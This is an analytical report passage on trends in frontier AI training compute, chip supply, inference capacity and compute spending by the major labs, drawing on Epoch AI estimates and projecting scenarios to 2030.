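Epoch AI summarized the growth in training compute as 4× to 5× per year. It currently estimates that training compute for the largest language models has grown 5× per year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4× to 6×.

Epoch AI's check of the trend starts from GPT-3 (3e23 FLOP in May 2020). The next table extends the check to xAI's Grok 4.

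| Model | Release | Estimated FLOP | Projection at 4× | Projection at 5× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2e25 | 1e25 | 3e25 |
| Gemini Ultra | December 2023 | 5e25 | 4e25 | 8e25 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5e26 | 3.5e26 | 1.1e27 |

GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra are a weak test of Epoch AI's trend because they were in the data used to fit it. Grok 4, released a year after the fit, is a better test and implies that training compute has grown about 4.3× per year since GPT-3.

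Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run in September 2026. If the trend had continued, the record would reach between 3.5e27 and 4.8e27 FLOP by December 2026. Larger runs may well be missing from the list, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the size or hardware of their newest models. Both companies have enough chips for a larger run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. With 16-bit arithmetic and 40% utilization, a run the size of Grok 4 would have occupied about 9% of them for 90 days.

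Grok 5 is a likely candidate for a new record, but it is late. 新智元's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026) reports that Musk planned to release it in the first quarter of 2026 but had not done so by early December. Musk has said it would have 6 trillion parameters, twice as many as Grok 4. In April he said Colossus 2 was training seven models at once, including one with 6 trillion parameters and one with 10 trillion.

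Parameter counts alone don't determine how much compute these runs need. If a 6-trillion-parameter model used a tenth of its parameters for each token and trained on 30 trillion tokens, the run would take about 1.1e26 FLOP, less than Grok 4 took. If it used a quarter of its parameters for each token and trained on 100 trillion tokens, the run would take 9e26 FLOP. All of Colossus 2, running for 90 days in 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilization, could perform about 4.6e27 FLOP, which is in line with the trend. But SpaceX divides the site among several models and supplies about 325,000 Nvidia GPUs to Anthropic under contract.

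### Where the growth came from and how much is left

Epoch AI split the growth since 2018 into its parts, using 63 models that were among the ten largest at release. The last column of the table gives the main limit on each part.

| Source of growth | Growth per year | Share of growth | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| More chips | 1.69× | 40% | Money, power and the size of sites |
| Longer runs | 1.53× | 33% | About nine months |
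| Faster chips | 1.41× | 27% | Pace of new chip generations |
| Better utilization | About 1.1× | Left out | Can't exceed 100% |

The first three rates multiply to about 3.6×, slightly less than the 4.2× that Epoch AI measured directly, because each rate is missing data for different models. The utilization figure comes from only 22 models, and Epoch AI considers it too weak to include. Raising utilization from 40% to 100% would be only a 2.5-fold improvement, and larger clusters tend to lower utilization.

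Longer runs have the clearest limit, because algorithms and chips keep improving while a model trains. Suppose a developer has a fixed release date and is deciding when to start. Starting a month earlier adds a month of computation, but commits the developer to algorithms and chips that are a month older. The best length is:

**run length in years = 1 ÷ ln(annual improvement in algorithms × annual improvement in chips)**

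Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve 3× per year, so the same result takes a third as much computing power a year later. It also estimates that chip price-performance improves 1.35× per year. With these rates, the formula gives a best training run length of 1 ÷ ln(3 × 1.35) years, or 8.6 months. The best length is about 12 months if algorithms improve only 2× per year, and under six months if they improve 6×.

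Training runs for the largest language models have grown 1.4× longer each year since 2020. At that rate they would reach the 8.6-month limit in May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. The same trend implies runs of more than four months in mid-2025, but Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a September 2025 report that Google DeepMind commissioned, cites reports that frontier runs had settled at around two months. Runs may therefore have stopped lengthening well before the limit. Lengthening them from two months to 8.6 would increase training compute 4.3-fold, or about one year of growth on the compute trend.

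Faster chips should continue to increase training compute, although some past gains came from switching to lower precision, which developers can't repeat many more times. Epoch AI counts 8-bit and 16-bit operations equally, so switching to 8-bit training can double a run's recorded compute without adding chips.

If training runs stop getting longer, adding chips and making them faster at past rates would increase training compute by only 2.4× per year. To keep training compute growing at 4× per year, developers would have to increase the number of chips per run 2.8-fold every year instead of 1.7-fold. They can do this for a while, since a frontier run used only about 2.5% of the world's installed computing power while it was under way, according to a 2025 estimate by Epoch AI.

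### Projections for 2030

Epoch AI's 2024 report on whether scaling can continue projected that a training run of 2e29 FLOP would be possible by 2030. *AI in 2030* extends the trend in training compute to 1e29 FLOP, which Epoch AI describes as 1,000 times the compute used to train the leading models of 2025. A cluster for such a run would cost about $200 billion and use gigawatts of electricity, in line with the 4 to 16 GW given in the previous section.

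Epoch AI has not published a lower figure for 2030 since then, and in November 2026 it still described the trends on its dashboard as set to continue through 2030. Its 2025 article on lead times is more pessimistic, but is mainly about a lab's total computing power. In that article, Epoch AI argued that labs could keep training compute growing 5× for another one to two years, until about 2027 at the latest, by giving training a larger share of their chips.

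Small differences in the growth rate and starting point lead to very different projections. The table starts from 5e26 FLOP, first at Grok 4's release and then at the end of 2026. The second case assumes that nobody trained a larger model in between.

| Starting date | Growth per year | Start of 2030 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | 4× | 2.6e29 | 1.0e30 |
| Mid-2025 | 5× | 7.0e29 | 3.5e30 |
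| End of 2026 | 4× | 3.2e28 | 1.3e29 |
| End of 2026 | 5× | 6.3e28 | 3.1e29 |

The highest projection is more than 100 times the lowest. Reading "by 2030" as the end of the year rather than the start raises a projection by a factor of four or five. Epoch AI's 1e29 is lower than both extrapolations from Grok 4's release because a trend line fitted to several large models passes through the middle of them, while Grok 4 was the largest model of its time.

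Cost helps rule out the highest values. A run of 1e29 FLOP takes about 35 billion H100e-hours with 8-bit arithmetic at 40% utilization. At $2 an hour, about what Anthropic paid in 2024, that would cost $70 billion. If computing power per dollar improves 30% a year for four years and the hourly price falls to match, the run would cost about $25 billion. Six months' use of a $200 billion cluster with a four-year life also costs $25 billion. At that lower hourly price, a 2e29 run would cost about $50 billion and a 3.5e30 run about $860 billion, which is roughly the total computing bill that OpenAI projected in July 2026.

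Training costs rose more slowly than training compute because chips became cheaper per operation. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that the cost of the largest runs had grown 2.4× per year since 2016 (95% interval: 2.0× to 3.1×), with the cost of hardware spread over its useful life. Epoch AI now puts growth in training costs at 3.5× per year. Over five years, 2.4× growth raises costs about 80-fold and 3.5× growth raises them about 525-fold, so the trend has become much harder to fund.

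### Research uses more chips than the final run

The projections above describe the final training run, which produces the released model. Before it starts, a lab trains many smaller models to test ideas, generates synthetic data (text that existing models write to train new ones) and trains some models it never releases. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates what share of three companies' research and development spending on computing went to final runs.

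| Company | Period | R&D computing spending | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | Oct. 2024–Sept. 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024–June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their spending when they went public. To estimate the cost of each company's released models, Denain and Wu divided the models' estimated FLOP by a typical chip speed and utilization to get chip-hours, then multiplied by a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. They matched each period's spending to models released one quarter later.

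MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share would be about 12%, although that is a minimum because the total still includes research on those models. Denain and Wu suggest that companies behind the frontier can skip some experiments by copying what worked for others. Their data can't settle the question because they cover only three companies and have wide margins of error.

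The shares also measure spending rather than operations. Final runs make up a larger share of operations than of spending because chips sit idle more often during experiments.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, a grader scores the answers, and training adjusts the model to make good answers more likely. Denain and Wu count this work on a released model as part of its final run. Most of the computing goes into generating the attempts, which is inference and uses chips inefficiently. Denain and Wu assume utilization of 15% to 35% for ordinary training but only 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning. (Their appendix gives an even lower range of 1% to 10%.)

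In 2025, Epoch AI cited reports that post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, could soon use as much computing power as pretraining, the initial stage, in which a model learns from a large body of data. If pretraining ran at 25% utilization and an equal number of reinforcement learning operations ran at 10%, training would take twice the FLOP of pretraining alone but 3.5 times the chip-hours. A forecast that converts FLOP to chips at 40% utilization would far underestimate the number of chips needed.

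Labs vary in how they divide their computing between research and serving customers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its computing about evenly between R&D and inference in 2025, after giving R&D a larger share in 2024. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's 2025 computing costs at $4.1 billion for R&D and $2.7 billion for inference, based on figures reported by The Information. No comparable estimate breaks down a leading lab's R&D computing into experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models.

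These shares make the 2030 projections much harder to meet. If final runs still took 10% of R&D computing, a $25 billion run would require an R&D computing budget of $250 billion, but OpenAI's plans imply spending an average of $171 billion a year on all its computing from 2028 to 2030. To afford the run, OpenAI would have to spend a much larger share of its R&D computing budget on final runs and cut back on the experiments it uses to decide what to train.

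### Whether demand will stay on the trend

A shortage of data could hold back larger training runs. If a developer increases parameters and data in equal proportion, a training run with 1,000 times as much compute needs about 32 times as much data. Epoch AI thinks developers could exhaust public text before 2027, but expects synthetic data, images and video to fill the gap. Developers are looking for new sources, and in August 2026 Musk said Grok 5 would train on all the data SpaceX had produced in 25 years, according to 新智元. Reinforcement learning eases the shortage because a model can attempt the same problem many times, but it works best where a computer can check the answers.

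The returns from larger pretraining runs could also be too low to justify their cost. OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time, in February 2025. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI says he believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller Anthropic model. Each earlier GPT model had used roughly 100 times as much training compute as the one before. OpenAI did not continue this pattern with GPT-5, which would have needed about 1e27 FLOP to do so.

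GPT-4.5 improved about as much as its size predicted. It scored about 20% higher than GPT-4o on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, and 26% higher on a set of hard mathematics problems. Across many models, a tenfold increase in training compute had recently added 14% and 19% on the same tests, according to Epoch AI. But reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through problems step by step, improved faster for less money. Since the first of them appeared in September 2024, the best score on Epoch AI's combined index of benchmarks has risen 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that don't reason. Their faster progress is a good reason to expect less growth in pretraining, but a weak one to expect less growth in training as a whole, since reinforcement learning also improves with more computing power.

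Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to match today's models each year, but labs have used these efficiency gains to train better models. Training compute has grown about 5× per year since 2020, even though algorithms improved about 3× per year for much of that time. Anthropic's spending on computing is growing 4× per year and OpenAI's 3×, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Computing power per dollar is also improving 30% to 40% a year, so even at OpenAI's slower rate of spending growth, computing power grows about 4× per year. These totals include inference, so training may not be growing as fast.

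Rising demand for inference can also give labs a reason to use more compute for training, as long as extra training can substitute for inference. Epoch AI finds that a tenfold increase in training compute can replace about a tenfold increase in inference compute for the same quality of results. For example, a lab that would use 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference could instead use 10 for each, reducing the total from 101 to 20.

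Governments or developers could deliberately slow training. Epoch AI's 2025 report names tight regulation as one of the most credible causes of a break in the trend. If training runs stopped growing for a year and then resumed growing at their old rate, the largest run in 2030 would be smaller by a factor of four or five. If labs kept buying chips during the halt, they could recover some of that loss quickly by using more of them in the next run.

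Automated research could push demand above the trend, because AI systems that design and run experiments would compete for the same chips as the experiments. If these systems mainly need more experiments, they could increase total demand for chips while leaving fewer for the final training run. Investors might also pay for much larger runs. In a simplified economic model that Epoch AI cites, which assumes that a large enough run can automate all work, the best level of AI investment quickly exceeds 10% of world GDP. The result depends on that assumption, and lab budgets are far below that level.

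## How much of the supply goes to inference and to each AI company

A training run can use only the chips that one developer controls and doesn't need for its customers. Four factors determine how many that is:

**chips in one run = world stock in operation × developer's share × share free for research × share of research chips in the run**

At the end of 2025, about 16 million H100e were running worldwide if installation takes one quarter. OpenAI used 11% of them, or 1.74 million, and roughly half of those went to research and development (R&D). If one training run used 40% of the R&D chips for three months, it would take 10% of a year's R&D computing. The 40% is a guess, but 10% is about the share of spending that Denain and Wu found for OpenAI's final runs in 2024. The run would have 350,000 H100e, or 2% of the world's working chips. In 90 days of 16-bit training at 40% utilization, those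 chips could perform about 1.1e27 FLOP, twice the estimate for Grok 4.

### Each lab's share

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30% of the computing power in operation at the end of 2025. Most of that range comes from uncertainty about how many of the chips sold were running. The table uses newer median estimates from Epoch AI's AI Chip Users explorer, which lists xAI as SpaceXAI because SpaceX has since bought it.

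| Lab | H100e, end of 2024 | H100e, end of 2025 | 90% interval for 2025 | Share of 16 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.39 million | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 0.42 million | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 0.21 million | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.25 million | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
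| SpaceXAI | 0.20 million | 0.64 million | 0.59–0.79 million | 4% |

The five labs used about 38% of the world's working computing power, up from roughly 30% a year earlier. Epoch AI doesn't break down the rest, but some of it probably goes to smaller developers, companies that serve open-weight models, and the recommender systems that choose posts and advertisements on social media.

OpenAI and Anthropic have been gaining share fastest. Epoch AI reports that some outside forecasters expect each to have 5 to 6 GW by the end of 2026. If the added capacity holds 1.2 million H100e per gigawatt, the two would have 11 million to 13 million H100e. If world sales grow 2.5× in 2026, about 41 million H100e would be in operation by then, and the two companies' combined share would rise from 18% to around 30%. They can't keep gaining share at that pace for many years, and once their share levels off,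 their compute can grow only as fast as the world's stock.

### How power and cloud bills become chip counts

OpenAI disclosed its capacity in gigawatts, and Epoch AI converts each year's increase into chips by assuming that OpenAI added the same mix of chip models that Nvidia was selling. For example, if OpenAI added 100 megawatts in a year when Nvidia sold equal numbers of two chips, one needing 1,500 watts and the other 1,000, Epoch AI would estimate that OpenAI added 40,000 of each. The first group would use 60 megawatts and the second 40.

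OpenAI's reported cloud bill, which was $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025, provides a check on the power-based estimates. Converting the bill at rental prices, as Epoch AI did for Anthropic's 2024 figure, gives 1.64 million H100e for the end of 2025, 6% below the power-based estimate. The same method gives 506,000 for 2024, about a third above the power-based estimate, so the close match for 2025 may be partly luck.

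The estimate for Anthropic is weaker because it starts from a claim by a rival, OpenAI, which told its investors in a memo that Anthropic had 1.4 GW at the end of 2025. That is about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, but Anthropic's cloud bill that year was 42% of OpenAI's. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, and it rents many of Amazon's and Google's cheaper chips, which could explain the gap. Satellite-based estimates put Amazon's Indiana campus alone at about 470,000 H100e, which offers some support for a total above 1 million.

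For Google DeepMind and Meta, Epoch AI starts from the chips the parent company owns and has to guess how much of their capacity the lab can use. Google's finance chief said about half of the company's machine-learning capacity served its cloud business in 2025. Epoch AI assumes DeepMind's models used about 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half, or 46% overall. Moving both shares to the ends of their plausible ranges would change the estimate more than any error in the count of Google's chips would.

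Estimates of a lab's computing power also depend on which chips are counted. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers on chips that OpenAI doesn't control. Including those chips could raise OpenAI's total by up to a quarter, but OpenAI couldn't use them for training.

### The split between research and inference

If all five labs split their computing between research and other uses about evenly, as OpenAI did in 2025, frontier research used about a fifth of the world's working chips. About 60% of Anthropic's computing budget went to research, a slightly larger share than OpenAI's.

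The division between inference and training is less clear in practice. Lennart Heim, a computing-policy researcher who cofounded Epoch AI, points out in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* that demand for inference peaks when customers are awake, while training runs continuously. A lab that buys enough chips for the afternoon peak therefore has spare ones at night. It can use them more easily for small experiments than for a large training run, which needs the same chips for weeks.

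Researchers also use inference. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, the value of OpenAI researchers' coding-agent use has recently doubled about every month. That pace can't last, since it would mean a 4,000-fold increase in a year, but after even a few more doublings, coding agents could be using a noticeable share of the chips that a lab counts as R&D.

### How many tokens the world's chips can produce

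Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how much text the world could generate with the chips it had at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumed that every GB200 and GB300 (about 3.4 million GPUs, with 40% of the world's computing speed) ran Kimi K2.6 in racks of 72. Kimi K2.6 is an open-weight mixture-of-experts model with a trillion parameters. Epoch AI also assumed that a typical request has 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, and that each user must receive at least 35 tokens per second.

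Inference has two stages. In prefill, the model processes the whole input at once, so the chips use each parameter many times per fetch, as in training. In decoding, the model generates one token at a time, and for each token the chips must fetch all 500 gigabytes of parameters and every user's saved context. The table gives the theoretical times for one GB200 rack serving 100 users.

| Stage | Time for arithmetic | Time for memory access |
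|---|---|---|
| Reading 8,000 tokens per user | 100 milliseconds | 1 millisecond |
| Writing 1,000 tokens per user | 50 milliseconds | 920 milliseconds |

Arithmetic limits reading and memory limits writing. Operators can overlap the two by processing one group's input while another group's output is waiting for memory. The total time is then whichever is longer, all the arithmetic or all the memory access:

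**tokens per second = 1,000 × users ÷ the larger of (0.0015 × users) and (0.869 + 0.0005 × users)**

The 0.869 seconds is the time to fetch the parameters 1,000 times. It is the same for one user or for hundreds, so adding users raises output until arithmetic becomes the limit at about 870 users. Beyond that, more users only make each one wait longer. With inputs of 25,000 tokens, the system reaches the limit at about 130 users, because the model has to compare each token it reads with all the earlier ones.

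Epoch AI also accounted for speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and a large model checks them together. With this technique, a rack's theoretical output is about 640,000 tokens per second.

Real systems are slower, so Epoch AI corrected its estimates using the public benchmark described in SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX*. It adjusted three numbers until its predictions fit 111 measured runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same design. In the best fit, chips reach 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory speed, and lose another 5 milliseconds per step. That cuts a rack's output to 400,000 tokens per second. This figure is an extrapolation, because the largest measured runs were much smaller than a full rack.

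| Input tokens per request | World output, tokens per second |
|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion |
| 25,000 | 6 billion |
| 128,000 | 0.5 billion |

The 40-fold range comes entirely from the length of the input. Agents working on large software projects, the fastest-growing use, often need the longest inputs, so capacity is smallest for them. The estimate leaves out 60% of the world's computing speed, which lowers it, and assumes that nobody uses these racks for training, which raises it.

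Epoch AI expected this capacity to grow 3.4× per year, the rate at which the chips' combined arithmetic speed was increasing. Their combined memory speed was growing faster, at 4.1× per year.

### How fast demand is growing

Epoch AI compared this supply with demand of 0.2 billion to 4 billion output tokens per second, growing about 10× per year. The growth rate comes from two counts of tokens processed, one by Google and one by the newsletter Exponential View for all providers. Both counts appear to combine input tokens with output tokens, and small models with large ones. If much of the growth was in short search summaries from small models, the computing power needed could have grown by far less than 10× per year.

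The demand range shows how much AI would be used if every software engineer who uses it daily, about 14 million people, used as much as staff at two technology companies. The low end is based on Meta, whose 85,000 employees averaged roughly 1 million output tokens a day. The high end is based on reports that some Apple engineers may spend up to $300 a day. At that rate, 14 million engineers working 250 days would spend about $1 trillion a year, nearly ten times what OpenAI and Anthropic currently earn. The high end is therefore closer to what engineers might use if someone else paid than to demand at current prices.

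These ranges are too wide to predict when a shortage would begin. At the stated growth rates, the ratio of demand to supply about triples each year. If all requests had the longest inputs, the high estimate of demand was already eight times supply. With short inputs, the high estimate would match supply in about a year and a half, and the low estimate would take more than four years.

Revenue is a better guide to growth because it gives little weight to cheap or free tokens. According to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026), OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August. That is equivalent to 7.5× per year, still about twice as fast as capacity grew. But Anthropic's revenue growth has since slowed, and the two labs were also taking customers from other uses of the same chips.

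### Whether the shortage arrived

The clearest signs of scarcity came before Epoch AI published its forecast. In late March 2026, some Claude subscribers used up a five-hour allowance in 20 minutes, Scientific American reports. Anthropic counted peak-hour use more heavily against usage limits and stopped some outside tools from drawing on flat-rate subscriptions. OpenAI began closing its video generator, Sora, while use of its coding tool was surging. In April, *AI's compute wars* (Axios, 2026) concluded that the industry wasn't buying enough computing power to meet demand, despite record capex.

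Usage limits don't necessarily mean that a lab is short of chips, though. A subscriber who uses ten times as much costs the provider about ten times as much but pays the same monthly fee, so a lab might limit heavy users even if it had chips to spare. Heim thinks the labs preferred limits to higher prices because limits let everyone keep some access. Changes to the limits when supply increased are better evidence. After Anthropic rented SpaceX's Colossus 1 in May, it doubled the five-hour limits for its coding tool and dropped the peak-hour reductions for most individual subscribers, which suggests that chips had been the constraint.

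Rental prices moved the same way. An H100 on a one-year contract cost about $3 an hour in 2023 and a little over $2 in 2024. By August 2025, three-year contracts were down to $1.30 an hour. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that prices had risen about 30% since the start of the year. Chips normally get cheaper to rent as better ones appear, so a rise that large is good evidence of a shortage.

Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 GPUs from October 2026, according to Epoch AI. That is about $11.50 per GPU-hour, roughly three times the 2025 price of a Blackwell on a three-year contract. A large block of working chips is worth a premium, so this isn't a market price, but Google agreed to it despite having more chips than any other company.

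The evidence since then is mixed. In November, Epoch AI found 4.6× annual growth in agentic inference capacity, well above the 3.4× in its May forecast. The two figures come from different models of inference, but if the newer one is right, demand growing 10× per year would outgrow supply by a factor of 2.2 each year instead of 2.9. Anthropic cut prices in the third quarter, and in December The Information reported unsold servers and falling rents. These developments also fit poorly with a worsening shortage.

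Supply for 2027 also looks less tight than the May forecast implied. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, the memory shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million frontier-model agents at once, or billions of agents on efficient open models. That is about one to six frontier-model agents for each of the world's 30 million software engineers.

This evidence suggests a real shortage in the first half of 2026 that eased, at least for older chips, as new capacity arrived. It doesn't show whether demand will outrun supply over several years. If demand does, Epoch AI expects the largest models to become more expensive and most people to switch to small ones, which are improving fast enough to match today's best models soon.

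### How inference pays for training and competes with it

Anthropic earned $4.5 billion in revenue in 2025. After paying for inference computing, it had $1.8 billion left, which covered less than half of its R&D computing bill. Investors paid for the rest.

That changed within months. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026. Most of the computing went to R&D, so inference cost less than $4.5 billion. That left at least $11.8 billion, more than the entire $8.945 billion computing bill. Some of it went to staff and cloud partners, but Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) still puts cash flow for the half-year at $3.9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from a case study of Anthropic that money is unlikely to be the first thing that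 stops frontier labs from adding computing power.

Anthropic took in $1.67 of revenue for each dollar it spent on inference computing in 2025, and at least $3.60 in early 2026. When chips are available to rent, a lab can use revenue from new customers to rent more of them for training. In a shortage, extra revenue can't buy chips quickly, so every chip that serves a new customer has to be taken from research. The lab can then limit its customers, as Anthropic did in the spring, or delay its training.

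The share of chips used for inference can greatly affect the size of a training run. If OpenAI has about 6 million H100e at the end of 2026 and divides them as in the 2025 example, one run would get 1.2 million, which could perform about 3.7e27 FLOP in 90 days. That is close to the trend in training compute. If inference took three-quarters of OpenAI's chips instead of half, the run would be half as large and about six months behind the trend.

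## Supply against training demand in 2030

The world will probably have far more AI chips in 2030 than the largest training run needs, but it is much less certain that one developer will control enough of them to carry out that run.

### Epoch AI's comparison from 2024

In its 2024 report on scaling to 2030, Epoch AI assumed that packaging and high-bandwidth memory would limit chip output. TSMC had been expanding its packaging capacity by 30% to 100% a year and planned to expand it by 60% a year through 2026. SK hynix projected 60% annual growth in demand for its high-bandwidth memory, and an analyst firm projected 45% growth in production. Epoch AI therefore assumed that the number of AI processor dies would grow by 30% to 100% a year.

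Epoch AI checked this range against chip companies' revenue forecasts. TSMC expected demand for AI servers to grow 50% a year. Epoch AI adjusted this for rising prices and got 35% more chips a year, but the formula in its footnote gives 45%. The bottom of its range may therefore be slightly too low.

Epoch AI also assumed that new chips would get 44% faster each year. Under both assumptions, the computing power sold would grow 1.9× to 2.9× a year. The 2.5× growth since 2024 is within that range.

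Wafer supply had little effect on Epoch AI's forecast. TSMC could make about 28 H100s from a wafer, so the 2 million that Nvidia was expected to sell in 2024 needed only 5% of TSMC's 5 nm capacity. Epoch AI expected data-center GPUs to take about 20% of leading-edge wafers through 2030, and calculated that a developer could train a model roughly ten times larger if GPUs took all of them. AI now uses nearly 60% of TSMC's 3 nm output, so it has already taken much of the capacity that Epoch AI expected to go to other chips.

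From this supply, Epoch AI estimated that one developer could use 100 million H100e in a single run, with an 80% interval of 20 million to 400 million. With 8-bit arithmetic at 40% utilization, 100 million H100e would perform 9e29 FLOP in about 130 days. Extrapolating the training trend to 2030 gave only 2e29 FLOP, so chip supply would allow a run 4.5 times as large, although power set a tighter limit than chips.

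The same report uses the figure of 100 million H100e in two ways. In the central estimate, it is the number of chips available to one training run after others are allocated to rivals and inference, which implies a world stock of about 385 million. Elsewhere, it is the world stock needed for a 2e29 FLOP run, which requires almost 20 million H100e, if one lab can get at most 20% of the world's chips.

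The interval may be wider than Epoch AI's reasoning supports. Epoch AI argued that developers would train for longer if chips were scarce, so long runs would coincide with slow growth in chip production. But its table of assumptions pairs long runs with fast growth and short runs with slow growth, which widens the interval at both ends.

### How much of the stock one run gets

In Epoch AI's central estimate, the largest training run uses 26% of the world's chips. In the OpenAI example from the previous section, the run used about 2%.

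| | Epoch AI's 2024 model | OpenAI example, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Lab's share of the world's chips | 33% | 11% |
| Share of the lab's chips not used for inference | 80% | 50% |
| Share of those chips in the largest run | 100% | 40% |
| Largest run's share of the world's chips | 26% | 2% |

The 33% was Google's estimated share at the start of 2024, when it had 0.4 million to 1.4 million H100e out of a world total of 1.5 million to 3.5 million. That share counted all of Google's recent TPUs, including those serving cloud customers and its other products. Google still owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, but Google DeepMind used only about a tenth of the computing power in operation.

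The 80% figure comes from an argument that labs should use about as much computing power to run a model as to train it. If a lab serves customers with last year's model while training a new one with four times as much compute, training takes four of every five chips. If training compute grew only 1.5× a year, training would, by the same argument, take three of every five. A slowdown in chip supply would therefore also reduce the share of chips used for training.

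In the 2024 model, a lab uses all its training chips for one run because it can use the cluster for inference afterward. This leaves no chips for experiments, which take most of a lab's research computing. With the shares from the OpenAI example, a world stock of 385 million H100e would support a run of about 8e28 FLOP, less than half of the trend projection.

### Three scenarios with late-2026 data

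The scenarios below are this report's own calculations. They start from the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, 13 million of them during that year. In every scenario, computing power per dollar improves 30% a year. Spending on chips grows 70% a year through 2027, so sales of computing power grow 2.2× a year over that period. The scenarios differ from 2028, when spending keeps growing 70% a year, stays at its 2027 level, or falls to half that level and stays there.

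The table gives all the H100e sold by the end of each year, before subtracting retired chips. The last column shows how many OpenAI would have if it kept quadrupling its computing power every year.

| End of year | Spending keeps growing | Spending flat from 2028 | Spending halves in 2028 | OpenAI, growing 4× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 20 million | 20 million | 20 million | 1.7 million |
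| 2026 | 49 million | 49 million | 49 million | 7 million |
| 2027 | 112 million | 112 million | 112 million | 28 million |
| 2028 | 253 million | 195 million | 153 million | 111 million |
| 2029 | 563 million | 302 million | 207 million | 445 million |
| 2030 | 1.25 billion | 442 million | 277 million | 1.78 billion |

Even if spending halves in 2028, the stock of computing power grows about 2.5-fold over the following three years, because buyers keep adding chips and each dollar buys more computing power than it did the year before.

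Epoch AI's 2024 estimate implies 385 million H100e, which falls between the totals for flat and halved spending. After two more years of data, the expected supply has therefore changed much less than the share likely to go to a single training run.

Continued 70% growth is best treated as an upper limit. It would raise the five hyperscalers' capex to roughly $6.4 trillion in 2030. If power per dollar of chips stays constant, annual capacity additions would grow from 18 GW in 2025 to about 256 GW in 2030, above Patel's EUV ceiling of 200 GW.

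The other two scenarios are not especially cautious either. All three assume that hyperscaler capex reaches about $1.3 trillion in 2027, above Goldman Sachs's forecast of $1.2 trillion, and that price-performance keeps improving at its long-run rate. If price-performance improved only 15% a year, the total with flat spending would be 294 million, almost as low as if spending had halved.

If chips lasted only four years, the 49 million H100e sold before 2027 would be out of use by the end of 2030. That would remove 4% of the stock if spending had kept growing, 11% if it had stayed flat and 18% if it had halved.

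### The stock compared with the largest runs

With 16-bit training at 40% utilization, a 2e29 FLOP run needs 32 million H100e for 180 days. To finish by the end of 2030, it would have to start around the beginning of July. If installation takes three months, the developer could use only chips sold by the end of March. By then, the world would have bought about 690 million H100e with continued growth, 330 million with flat spending and 220 million with halved spending.

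The next table compares those totals with training runs of several sizes. All the runs except the 2e29 one are the earlier extrapolations from Grok 4 to the end of 2030.

| Run | Growth and starting date | H100e needed | Spending keeps growing | Spending flat | Spending halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3e29 | 4× from end of 2026 | 21 million | 3% of stock | 6% | 9% |
| 2e29 | Epoch AI's 2024 projection | 32 million | 5% | 10% | 14% |
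| 3.1e29 | 5× from end of 2026 | 50 million | 7% | 15% | 22% |
| 1.0e30 | 4× from mid-2025 | 161 million | 23% | 48% | 72% |
| 3.5e30 | 5× from mid-2025 | 563 million | 82% | 169% | 252% |

If spending stays flat, a training run of 2e29 FLOP would use a tenth of the world's AI chips for six months. That is about five times the share in the OpenAI example, but well under half of the 26% share in Epoch AI's model. A run of 3.5e30 FLOP would need almost all of the world's AI chips even if spending kept growing, and would be impossible if spending stayed flat or halved.

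Numerical precision can change these requirements by more than a factor of four. The 2e29 run needs 16 million H100e with 8-bit training, but about 71 million with 16-bit training on Nvidia's Rubin. Rubin's H100e rating reflects its gain in 8-bit speed, which is much larger than its gain in 16-bit speed.

### When a lab outgrows the industry

Labs have so far increased their training compute partly by taking a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. If OpenAI kept quadrupling its computing power each year and dividing its chips as it does now, its largest run would reach roughly 1e30 FLOP by the end of 2030.

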